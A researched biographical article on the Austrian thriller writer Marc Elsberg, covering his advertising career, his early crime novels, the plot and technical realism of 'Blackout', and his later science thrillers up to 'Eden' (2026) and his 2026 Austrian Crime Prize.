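# Marc Elsberg: from advertising creative to author of technology thrillers

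## What did Marc Elsberg do before "Blackout"?

Marc Elsberg is the pen name of Marcus Rafelsberger, an Austrian novelist born in Vienna on 3 January 1967. He became known in 2012 with his fifth novel, "Blackout", about a power failure across much of Europe. He has since written more suspense novels based on researched science or technology, which his publisher calls science thrillers. In August 2026, the Austrian tabloid Heute reported in *"Blackout"-Star Marc Elsberg räumt jetzt ab* (2026) that he would receive that year's Austrian Crime Prize in October, a few months after his novel "Eden" was published.

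### Design school and advertising

Rafelsberger left school in 1985 and went on to study industrial design at the University of Applied Arts Vienna, where he has taught storytelling since 2021. Bookbot's *Marc Elsberg*, an undated author page from an online bookseller, says he studied economics before design. Deutsche Telekom, which profiled him for a series on digital responsibility, mentions only design. Both could be right, since a short biography could easily leave out a subject he abandoned. But only Bookbot mentions economics, and it cites no source, so the point is best treated as unconfirmed. Neither account says whether he finished the design degree.

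Elsberg started in advertising while he was still a student. According to Bookbot, he worked at a Vienna agency, first as a graphic designer and later as a copywriter. In an interview on *Marc Elsberg*, his author page at the publisher Penguin, he complained that a designer is not supposed to have ideas of his own: "you only ever pretty up other people's writing". He said he switched to writing so he could work on his own ideas. He says he turned to novels because he wanted to read a particular book, could not find it, and so decided to write it.

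In the same answer he applies the complaint to creative directors as well as graphic designers, which is a little odd, because most of a creative director's job is having and judging ideas. The creative director leads an agency's writers and designers, decides which of their proposals the client sees, and answers for the look and wording of the finished campaign. Rafelsberger held such posts in Vienna and Hamburg. He also worked as a strategy consultant. Before anyone writes a slogan, the strategist works out whom the campaign should reach, what those people already think of the product and what single message might change their minds. The creative team then works from that brief.

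Elsberg spent ten years as a copywriter and creative director at well-known agencies in Austria and Germany, according to an old author's note still on the site of the German mail-order shop jpc. The note lists chocolate bars, cars, banks, coffee and television channels among the things he advertised, and also mentions work on politicians' images. He won awards from the Creative Club Austria, an association of the country's advertising creatives, but the biographies that mention them do not name the campaigns.

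Only Bookbot gives dates for the Hamburg years. It has him moving there in 1995, working for several agencies and returning to Vienna in 2003. Two undated author's notes at jpc fit that order of events but don't confirm the years. The one under the name Rafelsberger has him living in Hamburg, and the one under Elsberg has him freelancing in Vienna as a strategy consultant and creative director. If the Hamburg note first appeared with his debut novel in 2000, its "ten years" would put the start of his career around 1990, when he was 23, which is plausible for someone who began as a student. If it was written for his second novel in 2004, it conflicts with Bookbot, which has him back in Vienna a year earlier, though the publisher may have been using an out-of-date biography, as often happens.

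According to a later biography, AbeBooks' *Marc Elsberg*, written around 2016, he worked in advertising for twenty years before becoming a bestselling novelist. Counting back from "Blackout", this again suggests that he started in the early 1990s. He does not seem to have left advertising as soon as the book succeeded. In December 2014, after he had published two bestselling thrillers, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle still listed his occupation as "Advertising strategist, author" in *Marc Elsberg* (2014).

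### The newspaper column

Alongside his agency work, he wrote a column for the Viennese daily Der Standard under the English title "No ad by Marcus Rafelsberger", a joke for readers who knew he worked in advertising. The title suggests that he wrote at least partly about advertising, but it is weak evidence of what the columns covered.

The column's dates are also approximate. It cannot predate October 1988, when Der Standard first appeared. Bookbot places it in Elsberg's student and agency years in Vienna, which by Bookbot's chronology means before he moved to Hamburg in 1995. Deutsche Telekom says only that it came before he became a novelist in 2000. The column therefore most likely dates from the early 1990s, but only Bookbot supports a date before 1995.

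Reference works still record Elsberg's work as a columnist. The German Literature Archive in Marbach, which keeps authority records on German-language writers, describes him in its record *Elsberg, Marc (1967-)* with one word, "Kolumnist" (columnist).

### Four novels as Marcus Rafelsberger

His first novel, "Saubermann", came out in 2000 with Espresso, a small Berlin publisher. It is a satire in which the fictional character who advertises a detergent becomes president. The German title means roughly "Mr Clean" and is also a word, usually scornful, for a public figure who makes a show of being spotless, so it fits both the mascot and the politician. The plot clearly draws on Rafelsberger's day job, in which he had sold consumer goods and worked on the images of politicians.

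"Das Prinzip Terz" ("The Terz Principle") followed in 2004, published by Emons, a Cologne house that specialises in regional crime fiction. Inspector Terz has to solve the death of the head of an advertising agency, and becomes a murderer himself in the course of the story. He therefore has a killing of his own to hide while he investigates, whereas readers of detective novels can usually rely on the investigator to want the truth to come out. The subtitle called the book Terz's first case, which suggests that author and publisher had a series in mind.

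Emons also published Rafelsberger's next two crime novels, "Menschenteufel" (2009), roughly "Human Devil", and "Wienerherz" (2011), or "Viennese Heart". Terz's name is in neither title. According to Bookbot, Rafelsberger had begun work on "Blackout", a much larger project, in 2007. If that is right, he spent about five years on it while still publishing crime fiction, so it was not a sudden change of direction after "Wienerherz".

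None of these four novels made him widely known, and his later publishers have given them little attention. Penguin Random House's American author page, *Marc Elsberg*, calls "Blackout" his "debut thriller". That is defensible if the earlier satire and three detective stories don't count as thrillers, but a reader who knew nothing else would think "Blackout" was his first book. Deutsche Telekom correctly counts it as his fifth novel.

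### From Rafelsberger to Elsberg

The catalogue site Open Library dates the pseudonym to 2012 and gives no reason for it. "Marc Elsberg" is his original name, Marcus Rafelsberger, with letters dropped from the ends of each part. It is shorter and presumably easier for foreign readers, which may be why he chose it.

The timing of the name change is a better clue to its purpose. In 2012 he also moved from Emons to Blanvalet, an imprint of what is now the Penguin Random House group, and from local crime stories to an international disaster plot. A new name allowed a large publisher to present a 45-year-old with four modestly known books as a new author, as the American "debut thriller" line does. Secrecy is very unlikely to have been the aim, since DW printed his real name at the top of its 2014 profile and DLA Marbach lists Rafelsberger as his name at birth.

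## How did "Blackout" make his name, and how realistic is it?

"Blackout" was Elsberg's first bestseller, and both thriller fans and disaster planners read it. In the novel, hackers leave much of Europe without electricity for more than two weeks. The experts who have commented on it largely accept the cause and consequences he describes, but most think an outage so wide and so long is very unlikely.

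### Research and publication

If Elsberg began the book in 2007, as Bookbot reports, he started soon after a real power failure across much of Europe. On 4 November 2006, the power company E.ON switched off a high-voltage line over the river Ems in northern Germany to let a cruise ship pass. Other lines overloaded, and some 15 million people lost power for an hour and a half, according to Steinke's *In the heart of Hertz*, an article in the company magazine of the industrial supplier Schaeffler. Elsberg retells the episode in the novel, where a grid operator near Cologne groans that the new failure is worse than 2006. The 2006 failure may have given him the idea for the book.

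Elsberg interviewed intelligence and computer security officials for the novel, according to WordDisk's *Blackout (Elsberg novel)*, an online encyclopedia entry that doesn't name them. He evidently studied the grid too. The early chapters are set in real control rooms, described down to the dimensions of the wall displays, and explain the traffic-light system European operators use to warn each other of trouble. The civil protection specialists Wolfram Geier and Peter Lauwe call the novel well researched in their contribution to *Blackout* (2023), by Erlach, Haas and colleagues, an issue of the German politics journal *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*.

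Geier and Lauwe also write that the novel builds on a study for the German parliament, whose technology assessment office had asked what would happen if several German states lost power for at least two weeks. Thomas Petermann, Harald Bradke and colleagues reported in 2010, and the study came out as a book in 2011. They concluded that after a few days the authorities could no longer supply the population properly, and that society as a whole might collapse. The study covered telecommunications, transport, water and sewage, food, health care, finance and public institutions, according to *Blackout* (2015), a talk by Riehm, a member of the assessment office. Two parliamentary committees held a public hearing on the findings on 25 May 2011 (minutes in Deutscher Bundestag, *Gefährdung und Verletzbarkeit moderner Gesellschaften*, 2011).

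In Steinke's article, however, Elsberg says the study "confirmed" that his scenario was possible, which implies that he already had it. If he began in 2007, he can't have taken the idea from the study, but he had about a year to use the study before the novel appeared. The two-week outage and the list of failing services in the novel match the study so closely that he probably did use it, although anyone who thought through a long power failure would arrive at much the same list.

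Elsberg's blackout covers a much larger area than the one in the study. If only a few German states lose power, the others can send help. In the novel, Michelsen, an official at the interior ministry in Berlin, warns her colleagues that no state can count on its neighbours, because they have all lost power.

The imprint page of the first edition of Elsberg's *BLACKOUT* (2012) lists the Michael Gaeb literary agency as his representative, so he presumably reached Blanvalet through an agent, the usual way into a large publishing house.

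### The plot

The story opens on a Friday evening in February. Piero Manzano, an Italian computer specialist and former hacker, is driving home through Milan when the traffic lights go out and a lorry hits his car. That night he finds a strange code on his electricity meter and disables it. He concludes that someone caused the power failure deliberately.

Nobody wants to listen to Manzano. He describes the code in an online forum and tries to phone Enel, the electricity company, but can't get through. At a police station, an exhausted officer tells him that other visitors have already blamed aliens, the Chinese and the Freemasons. When Manzano films the conversation to prove he gave a warning, the officer takes his phone and deletes the recording.

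Elsberg cuts between Manzano and people elsewhere in Europe, among them grid operators in Rome, Michelsen's crisis team in Berlin, a camerawoman in Paris and four women stranded at a motorway service area without fuel. By Saturday morning about 70 per cent of Germany has no power. Michelsen expects to have to evacuate tower blocks within a day or so, because people can't flush their toilets and disease could spread.

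Hausknecht's review *Marc Elsberg, Blackout* (2023), published by Trier University, describes Manzano as at first the only person to recognise the attack, which puts him between the hackers and the investigators. Suspicious e-mails on his laptop make him a suspect, so he has to run from the police while he looks for the attackers. Meanwhile, several nuclear power stations come close to an accident. Manzano eventually helps to restore the power. Elsberg returned to the character years later in "Eden".

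### How the grid fails

Power companies can store very little electricity, so at every moment the plants must produce as much as consumers use. Grid frequency shows whether they do. European generators turn in step and produce alternating current at 50 cycles per second, or 50 hertz. When consumers draw more power than the plants supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, and when they draw less, the generators speed up and it rises. Steinke writes that a fall of just one per cent, or half a hertz, already causes problems.

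Elsberg's attackers upset this balance through smart meters, networked electricity meters that report a household's consumption and, in some designs, let the supplier cut it off remotely. If many meters cut off their households at the same moment, much of the demand disappears while the plants are still running at full power. In the Rome control room, the operator Valentina Condotto sees the frequency jump, and automatic systems disconnect northern Italy before she can act. Sweden follows. Elsberg chose the two countries well, since both were among the first to put such meters into almost every home.

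The grid's own safety systems then spread the failure. A generator that spins too fast can tear itself apart, so protective equipment disconnects it. If too many plants disconnect, too little power is left for the remaining consumers, and the frequency swings from too high to too low. More equipment then reaches its limits and switches off. The lines that normally let neighbouring countries help each other also carry the disturbance across borders.

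One scene hints that more than the meters has been targeted. At a hydroelectric plant on the Danube, the engineer Herwig Oberstätter hears that his generators are running too fast, but the control room screens show them running too slowly, so his colleagues send more water through the turbines. If he is right, the staff are making things worse because they trust false readings.

Restarting the grid is slow. Kai Michels, an electrical engineer interviewed in the University of Bremen's *We Are Turning Hamburg off Now*, explains that some power stations have diesel generators that let them start on their own. But the appliances that were running when the power failed are still switched on, and their combined demand would immediately shut down a single plant again. Operators therefore have to disconnect most consumers, start plants individually and connect them step by step. Michels adds that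 they would have to coordinate this without working phones, and have practised it only in theory.

In the meantime other services fail one after another:

- **Water:** Without electric pumps, taps run dry and toilets stop flushing, first of all in tall buildings.
- **Fuel:** Few filling stations have backup power for their pumps, so cars stop, and so do the lorries that should bring diesel to emergency generators.
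- **Food and payments:** Shops lose their refrigeration, tills and ordering systems, and cash machines stop working.
- **Hospitals:** Michelsen gives many of them 24 to 72 hours of emergency power.
- **Nuclear plants:** A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, and pumps must carry that heat away. Diesel generators can drive them only as long as the fuel lasts.

### What experts make of it

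Michels finds the tampered meters plausible. He worries more about power stations with remote maintenance and small local operators than about the control centres of the large grids, which he considers very well protected. He says German nuclear plants were safe from hackers because their controls dated from the 1970s and contained no computers. In a long outage, they would still have been in danger if their diesel ran out. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. Dennis-Kenji Kipker, a legal scholar interviewed alongside Michels, knew of no widespread attack on German infrastructure but also thought the danger was real.

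Berit Erlach, who works for a joint energy project of the German science academies, describes a mechanism similar to Elsberg's in her contribution to the journal issue. She warns that more and more solar panels, batteries, cars, heat pumps and fridges can be controlled over the internet, and that an attacker who switched enough of them on or off at once could destabilise the grid. She thinks this risk is still small but growing, so the cause Elsberg chose in 2012 looks more realistic now than it did then.

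She is much less worried that an outage will happen at all. She defines a blackout as an unplanned outage that covers an area too large for its neighbours to supply and lasts long enough to do serious damage. Post-war Germany has never had one. In 2022 the average customer there was without power for about 12 minutes. If power stations ran short of fuel, operators would normally know a day ahead and could cut off a few big factories, then whole districts in turn, to keep the rest of the grid running. A sudden attack like the one in Elsberg's novel would give them no such warning, so this reassurance applies better to gas shortages than to his scenario.

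In April 2022 Robert Schürhuber, an engineer at Graz University of Technology, called a complete blackout across Austria very unlikely. He thought the grid would more probably split into several parts, some of which could not supply all their customers, and he expected operators to restore most of it within a day. That recovery time is a more damaging objection to the novel than doubts about the hackers, because almost everything terrible in the book depends on a long outage. Elsberg needs attackers who can keep the grid down after the first night, and in the novel Manzano's power does come back briefly before failing again.

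Geier and Lauwe also consider a long, widespread blackout unlikely, though they admire the book. Civil protection staff had taken the possibility seriously well before the book came out. In 2004 they held a national exercise based on a large power failure in an extreme winter, and afterwards they wrote a crisis handbook. Geier and Lauwe credit Elsberg with bringing the subject to an audience of millions.

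His picture of how people would behave is harder to judge. Genner and Spissinger, in an essay on the political right, summarise the novel as a descent from queues and fights over petrol to looting. New York had widespread looting in its 1977 blackout, but in the 2003 blackout restaurants gave away food and people held street parties. In a Berlin survey, about 87 per cent said they would tend to share scarce goods such as water and batteries with strangers, though people like to give answers that make them look good. Elsberg does include some kindness. The Paris camerawoman, for example, films neighbours lending each other food and carrying shopping upstairs for the elderly. Hausknecht concedes that some readers may find parts of the plot sensationalist, but she recommends the book. A note at the front of the novel states that it does not claim to be factual, although real companies appear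 in the story.

### Two recent outages

On 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed completely at 12:33 p.m. Trains stopped, supermarkets closed and phone calls became difficult. European grid operators published their final report in March 2026, and three engineers discussed it the same day in Science Media Center Germany's *Stromausfall in Spanien 2025* (2026). The trouble began when voltage, the electrical pressure in the lines, rose too high across Spain. Some conventional power stations did less to hold it down than they should have, renewable plants were not set up to regulate it, and staff had to switch other equipment by hand, which took too long. Plants then disconnected themselves, which pushed the voltage up further and set off more disconnections. With too little generation left, the frequency fell, and the peninsula separated from the rest of the European grid.

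The cascade is much like Elsberg's, but it happened without an attacker. It also stopped at the edge of the peninsula, and most people had power again by the early hours of the next morning.

The outage in south-west Berlin in January 2026 was far smaller and lasted longer. About 45,000 households in the district of Steglitz-Zehlendorf had no electricity for several days, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *Interview with Prof. Martin Voss at the Deutsche Welle about the power* (2026). The notice gives no cause, so only extent and duration can be compared. Voss, a disaster researcher, criticised decades of low spending on preparation and found that responsibility for the response was spread over many bodies. Michelsen has a similar problem in the novel, where the federal government can only urge the states to declare a disaster.

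| Outage | Extent | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blackout" (fiction) | Large parts of Europe | More than two weeks | Hausknecht |
| Münsterland, Germany, 2005 | 250,000 people | Up to six days | Erlach and colleagues |
| Western Europe, 2006 | 15 million people | 1.5 hours | Steinke |
| Chenzhou, China, 2008 | 4 million people | Nearly two weeks | Steinke |
| Ukraine, 2015 (cyberattack) | Several hundred thousand people | Several hours | Erlach and colleagues |
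| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Both national grids | Less than a day | Science Media Center Germany |
| Berlin, 2026 | 45,000 households | Several days | Freie Universität Berlin |

The long outages here were local or regional, and the ones that crossed borders were short. This is because snow and ice bring down pylons, which crews must rebuild, whereas a cascade switches equipment off and usually leaves most of it intact. Elsberg's blackout spreads as far as a cascade and lasts as long as an outage caused by a winter storm, which only a persistent attacker could plausibly achieve.

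### Blackout warnings in politics

Tobias Haas and Daniel Häfner argue in the journal issue that German warnings of power shortages have always served interests in energy policy. In 1975 Hans Filbinger, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, predicted that the lights would go out by 1980 unless a nuclear plant was built at Wyhl. Protesters stopped the plant, and the lights stayed on. More recently, opponents of wind and solar power have made the same threat. On the website of the Deutschland-Kurier, a paper close to the far-right AfD, Haas and Häfner counted eight articles about blackouts in 2021 and about 60 in 2023. They don't mention Elsberg's novel.

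Genner and Spissinger open with "Blackout" and remark that its subtitle, "Tomorrow it will be too late", could just as well be a political slogan. They criticize the AfD, which claims that the move to renewable energy will inevitably cause a blackout and then civil disorder. Because the subject sounds purely technical, they argue, it helps the party present its positions on climate, Russia and migration as common sense. They do not accuse Elsberg of helping the party. His plot would not suit it well, since hackers, not wind turbines, cause the outage, but the party could more easily use his images of looting and state failure.

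### Sales, translations and the series

The novel reached second place on the Spiegel bestseller list, the standard German ranking, in July 2013, more than a year after publication. By October 2021 it had spent almost 200 weeks on the list, according to the publisher's text for the premium edition, *BLACKOUT* (2021). It also won the entertainment category of the Wissensbuch des Jahres, a German prize for books that convey knowledge, in 2012.

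The number of copies sold is less certain. A widely repeated figure of more than 1.8 million in German-speaking countries alone is attributed to a Hamburger Abendblatt article from 30 January 2013, when the book had been out for less than a year. But WordDisk gives one million copies worldwide, in fifteen languages, as of 2016. The two figures cannot both be right for those dates, so somebody may have updated the larger one later without changing the reference. "More than a million worldwide" is safer, and the publisher's English-language text, as reproduced by the Australian bookshop Abbey's, also gives a figure of over a million.

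Marshall Yarbrough's English translation came out on 9 February 2017, according to the German bookseller Hugendubel's listing for *Blackout*. On its page for the book, the British publisher Penguin repeats the "debut" label and quotes the thriller writer Lee Child as saying "this will happen one day", a stronger claim than any of the engineers and civil protection specialists made.

W&B Television adapted the book as a series for the streaming service Joyn and the broadcaster Sat.1, with Moritz Bleibtreu in the lead. Blanvalet published the premium edition on 25 October 2021, with pictures from the series and a new short story set ten years after the blackout. It also includes essays by the heads of the German federal agencies responsible for grid regulation and civil protection. In 2022 the grid regulator called a large-scale blackout "extremely unlikely".

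## What did he write after "Blackout", and how was it received?

Elsberg has published six novels since "Blackout", one every two or three years, each on a new subject: personal data, genetics, economics, international law, the climate and the extinction of species. Critics have mostly praised the topics and the research, and have said less about the characters.

### "Zero" (2014)

"Zero" is a thriller about big data, the large-scale collection and analysis of personal data to predict or steer what people do. The main character, Cynthia Bonsant, is a newspaper journalist who distrusts gadgets and struggles to get her phone to work.

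In the first chapter of Elsberg's *ZERO*, an activist group called Zero flies a camera drone at the American president while he plays golf. More cameras follow him into his holiday home, and the group broadcasts his panic live. Cynthia's editor wants the story and hands her a pair of smart glasses, which project information into the wearer's field of view. A new supplier has lent them to the paper for testing. Soon afterwards, a teenage friend of Cynthia's daughter Viola uses the glasses to scan passers-by in London, chases a criminal and dies in the shooting that follows. Cynthia's enquiries lead her to Freemee, a rival of Facebook.

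Elsberg wrote the book after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about mass surveillance, and Zero's first video names several programmes that Snowden exposed. But the group's main target is business. It mocks people who call the state "Big Brother" while they carry phones that record where they go. After the shooting, Zero adds that banks, supermarkets and car makers are hunting people too, and that the public prefers not to know because the services are convenient.

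### How Freemee steers people

Freemee's members sell it their data for money or credits, so it does not have to spy on them, as a reader explains on NetGalley, a site where publishers offer advance copies. In return, members can also get advice on what to eat, where to go, how to act and whom to be seen with, and younger members get help with their studies and careers. In the film version, according to Plex's page for *Zero*, the advice comes in real time from "act apps" and covers every area of behaviour.

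Freemee has power because its advice works. Members who benefit from one tip have reason to follow the next and to share more data, which improves the program's predictions. Eventually they stop asking why it recommends something. Whoever sets the program's goals can then change what millions of people do, and members can't easily tell whether a tip serves them or the company.

This could go wrong without anyone intending harm. In an invented example, an app advises a shy boy to change his clothes, then change his friends, then speak up more. Each step makes him more popular, so the program learns that boldness works for him and recommends more of it. Eventually he does something dangerous. Nobody at the company told him to, but he would not have done it without the app.

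The NetGalley reader describes a similar pattern in the novel, where people start to act unlike themselves. Freemee also affects people who never joined, as shops go out of business because the apps don't favour them. The deaths then mount up, and according to the description of the 2019 reissue on Penguin Australia's site (Penguin Australia, 2019), hundreds of members take their own lives.

### The comparison with Cambridge Analytica

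Simon Pare's English translation of *Zero* came out on 12 July 2018, according to The Portobello Bookshop's *Zero* (2018). Barry Forshaw reviewed it for the Guardian that month and wrote, as quoted in Penguin Australia's *Zero* (2018), "Elsberg is nothing if not prescient; this is all pre-Cambridge Analytica." The publisher later reissued the book as "Code Zero".

In 2014 the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz on Facebook to gather data for Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. About 270,000 people installed the app, which also collected information about their friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. The firm used the data to sort American voters by personality, so that campaigns could send each type a different message. The scandal broke in March 2018, so it was still recent news when Forshaw's readers learned of the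 novel, which had been on sale in German for four years.

He was right about the dates, and the novel and the scandal share the central idea that a company can use personal data to change behaviour as well as predict it. But Freemee's members sell their data willingly, while most of the people in Kogan's data had never agreed to share theirs. Freemee is also far more effective than Cambridge Analytica. Britain's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used common techniques, and nobody has shown that it swung an election.

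In June 2014, the year the novel came out, Facebook researchers reported that they had altered the news feeds of almost 690,000 users without telling them, to see whether it changed their mood. Users who saw fewer cheerful posts went on to write gloomier ones, though the effect was tiny. The experiment is closer to Freemee's method than targeted advertising is, because Facebook adjusted what people saw and measured how they behaved afterwards.

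### Reviews and the film of "Zero"

The German press also liked the book's timing. The business daily Handelsblatt, quoted by the festival European Literature Days, called the novel an appeal to society to discuss the digital revolution before its consequences overran everyone. The tabloid Bild thought it made Elsberg the spokesman for perhaps the most important debate of the day. The British blog The Eloquent Page found the novel thoroughly entertaining in its review, *Zero by Marc Elsberg* (2018).

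Penguin Australia quotes fifteen reviews. Publishers choose such quotations to sell books, so the absence of complaints means little. It is more telling that most praise the subject or the realism and only one mentions the characters. The opening chapter suggests why, since Cynthia knows so little about technology that her colleagues have to explain smart glasses to her, including how the frame carries sound through the bones behind her ears. This helps readers who know as little as she does, but it makes the conversation sound like a product demonstration. Zero's video is also a lecture, though a funny one, in which the speaker's face keeps changing from George Orwell's into those of various heads of government.

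The public broadcaster WDR made the novel into an 89-minute television film. Jochen Alexander Freydank directed it from a screenplay by Johannes Betz, and Heike Makatsch played Cynthia. Film Festival Cologne's *ZERO* (2021) lists a screening on 23 October 2021, and the national channel ARD broadcast the film the same year.

The boy's death sets off Cynthia's investigation in the film too, and the activists secretly recruit Viola behind her mother's back. In a comment on the *Screen adaptation* page of Marc Elsberg's website, Makatsch said that the scenario, more than six years old, no longer seemed far-fetched. The film has an audience rating of 4.7 out of 10 on Plex, which doesn't show how many people voted.

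### "Helix" (2016)

"Helix" is about genetic engineering. The American secretary of state dies on a visit to Munich, and the post-mortem reveals a strange mark on his heart. Elsewhere, employees of a chemical company find crops and farm animals that should not exist. At a Californian fertility clinic, a doctor offers to improve the genes of a couple's future child, and says that a secret programme has already produced about a hundred exceptionally gifted children.

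The novel was again well timed, as researchers had made CRISPR a cheap and fairly precise gene-editing tool only a few years earlier. In November 2018, two years after the novel, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV by disabling a single gene. Elsberg's prodigies are much further from reality, because intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, most with a tiny effect, and nobody knows how to change so many safely.

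The broadcaster NDR found the novel exciting and educational. Elsberg also released a companion app, "Operation Helix". There seems to be no English edition of the novel, as Penguin Australia's author note lists "Blackout", "Code Zero" and "Greed" but omits it.

### "Greed" (2019)

In "Greed", a new economic crisis has brought protesters onto the streets. The Nobel prizewinner Herbert Thompson dies in an apparent car accident on his way to a summit in Berlin, where he wanted to present a formula for general prosperity. Jan Wutte, who witnesses the crash, knows it was murder and tries to find out what Thompson had discovered while the killers come after him. An English edition followed in 2020.

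Thompson's idea comes from real research by the physicist Ole Peters and his group at the London Mathematical Laboratory, an independent institute. Peters compares the average result for many people who each take a risk once with the average result for one person who takes the same risk repeatedly. If the two averages are equal, the process is ergodic. Peters argues that economists often use the first average when the second is what matters to a person's life.

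A coin game, which is not from the novel, shows the difference. Each player starts with €100 and tosses a fair coin every round. Heads multiplies the player's money by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. After one round, half the players can be expected to have €150 and half €60, an average of €105. But a player who wins once and loses once has 100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = €90. Over many rounds, heads and tails come up about equally often, so a lone player loses about 5 per cent a round. The average across all players still rises because a very few are extremely lucky.

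Now two players toss separate coins, pool their money after each round and split it equally. In the first round Anna throws heads and Ben tails, so they have €150 and €60, and each takes €105. In the second round Anna throws tails and Ben heads, and they end up with €110.25 each. Without sharing, the same tosses would have left each of them with €90. Sharing helps because it reduces the swings in each player's money, and swings reduce long-term growth when gains and losses multiply.

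Two players can also both throw tails, so a pair does not always do this well. The long-run results are:

| Players who share | Change per round | Typical value of €100 after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.1% | about €0.50 |
| 2 | −0.2% | about €82 |
| 3 | +1.6% | about €480 |

With more players, the growth rate approaches 5 per cent. Elsberg was taken with the idea and also wrote an essay about it in 2019, calling it a "paradigm shift" in the subtitle.

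Many economists disagree with that description. Investors have long known that it helps to spread money over several risks and rebalance regularly, and insurance also works by pooling risks. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people judge wealth by its logarithm, so that a doubling means as much to a poor person as to a rich one. Anyone who values wealth this way would already refuse to play the coin game alone. Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang objected in Nature Physics in 2020 that the standard theory of decisions under risk does not assume ergodicity.

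Peters answers that Bernoulli had to assume a psychological taste, whereas he can derive the same rule from the way wealth grows. Researchers can test this difference, because his theory predicts that people should be cautious when gains multiply, but that the same people should care only about the average when gains add up. David Meder and colleagues in Denmark found such a shift in a small experiment, published in 2021. The result supports Peters on how people decide, but not his larger claim that economics needs new foundations.

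For the novel, the limits of the coin game matter more than this dispute. The players gain from sharing only because their coins fall independently. If every coin showed tails at once, as roughly happens in a worldwide recession, sharing would save nobody. The lucky player must also keep handing over money when it would be tempting to leave. Thompson's formula therefore gives a good reason to cooperate in ordinary times but is a weaker remedy for the kind of crisis in which Elsberg sets the story.

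### "The President's Fall" (2021) and "°C – Celsius" (2023)

Elsberg moved from science to law in "The President's Fall". Greek police arrest a former American president in Athens on behalf of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and crimes against humanity. The White House threatens the court and the European Union, and a team prepares to free the former president by force. Dana Marin, a young lawyer for the court, has to protect the case and a whistleblower whose evidence the court needs.

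The novel's legal premise is sound. The United States has never joined the International Criminal Court, but the court can prosecute foreigners for crimes committed in a member country. A 2002 American law allows the president to use force to free Americans whom the court detains. In March 2025 police in Manila arrested Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, on a warrant from the court. Duterte's own government handed him over, however, whereas the United States tries to get Elsberg's ex-president back.

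"°C – Celsius" is about solar geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Volcanoes have shown that the principle works. Sulphur from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two. The politics are harder, because one country could start on its own and change the rainfall of others. It would also have to keep going, since the suppressed warming would return quickly if it stopped. Elsberg builds the thriller on the question of who gets to decide. His website calls the book "an original climate thriller".

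### "Eden" (2026)

In "Eden", whose German subtitle means "When the dying begins", Elsberg brings back Piero Manzano, the former hacker from "Blackout". The story opens with a giant squid, normally a deep-sea animal, attacking a whale shark in front of tourists in the Caribbean. Swarms of dead fish turn up in the Bay of Trieste, and the ground in the Amazon region dries and cracks. The news hardly covers any of it. According to the book's page on Elsberg's website, Manzano's new AI program connects such events and predicts a worldwide crisis within weeks.

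As in "Blackout", Manzano has to get people to heed a warning, but this time his nephew Linus Strand, an influencer, helps him publicise it. Strand has no interest in the environment until he meets the marine biologist Sarah Keller and realises that his followers could be useful. Companies with a lot to lose try to silence all three.

The least plausible part is probably the speed. Fisheries can collapse within a few years, and a failed harvest can push up food prices in months, but the loss of species usually does its damage over decades. A thriller can hardly span decades, so Elsberg needs several systems to fail together. The website also describes the story as perfect for the screen, which sounds like an appeal to film producers. It quotes the Austrian broadcaster ORF saying that Elsberg always has his finger on the pulse, but that is praise for the author, not a review of "Eden".

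### Sales and prizes

"Blackout" and "Zero" both won the Wissensbuch des Jahres, and the second win, in 2014, made Marc Elsberg the first author to receive the prize twice. "Helix" and "Greed" won a different award, for the best business crime novel, which the auditing firm Ebner Stolz sponsors. A biography published by the European Commission mistakenly lists all four books as winners of the Wissensbuch des Jahres, probably because it confuses the two awards. According to *The success story*, the page of Elsberg's website that lists his sales and awards, only "Blackout" and "Zero" won that prize, and an author is unlikely to leave two prizes out of his own publicity.

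| Novel | Success reported on Elsberg's website | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| "Zero" | More than 75 weeks on the Spiegel bestseller list | Wissensbuch des Jahres 2014 |
| "Helix" | 53 weeks on the Spiegel bestseller list | Ebner Stolz award 2017 |
| "Greed" | More than 265,000 copies | Ebner Stolz award 2020 |
| "The President's Fall" | More than 200,000 copies | None listed |

The page gives no figures for "°C – Celsius" or "Eden". None of the later books has been nearly as successful as "Blackout", which spent more than 280 weeks on the list, but sales in the hundreds of thousands are exceptional for a German-language novel.

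The Austrian Crime Prize 2026 appears to have gone to Elsberg for his work as a whole, since the organisers name no winning title. More than 100 booksellers, bloggers and journalists voted, according to APA-OTS's announcement of 6 August, *Der Österreichische Krimipreis 2026 geht an Marc Elsberg!* (2026). With no small jury to explain the choice, the organisers give only the general criteria. The prize is for authors whose crime novels are convincing in content and style, show the genre's relevance to society and take it in new directions. Of these criteria, Elsberg's books best fit relevance to society.

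The ceremony took place as planned on 18 October in Velden, a resort on Lake Wörth, as APA-OTS's *Österreichischer Krimipreis 2026 an Marc Elsberg verliehen* (2026) confirms. The crime writer Bernhard Aichner, founder of the festival that presented the prize, gave the speech in Elsberg's honour. Elsberg called the prize very special, but said he would also be pleased if the world copied from him less often.

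## Why is he invited to speak, and what does he say about technology?

"Blackout" and "Zero" turned two dry subjects, grid security and data protection, into popular stories. Ministries, power companies and IT firms have to explain the same subjects, and a bestselling novelist probably draws a bigger crowd than an engineer. He is friendlier to technology than his plots suggest. He likes progress, and his main complaint is that some companies know far more about people than those people know about them.

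### Talks for ministries, utilities and companies

According to *An acknowledged expert*, the part of Marc Elsberg's website about his talks, he has given more than 198 speeches since 2013. The website gives no dates, but it calls the German interior ministry by a name used only from 2018 to 2021, so the count probably stops around then. That would mean two or three talks a month. "Speeches" is a loose term, since the list of hosts mixes lectures with readings, panel discussions and even an article for a security company.

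| Host | What it is | Elsberg's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Office of Civil Protection and Disaster Assistance | German disaster agency | Lecture, "Is it all just fiction?" |
| Federal Network Agency | German energy and telecoms regulator | Lecture and panel discussion |
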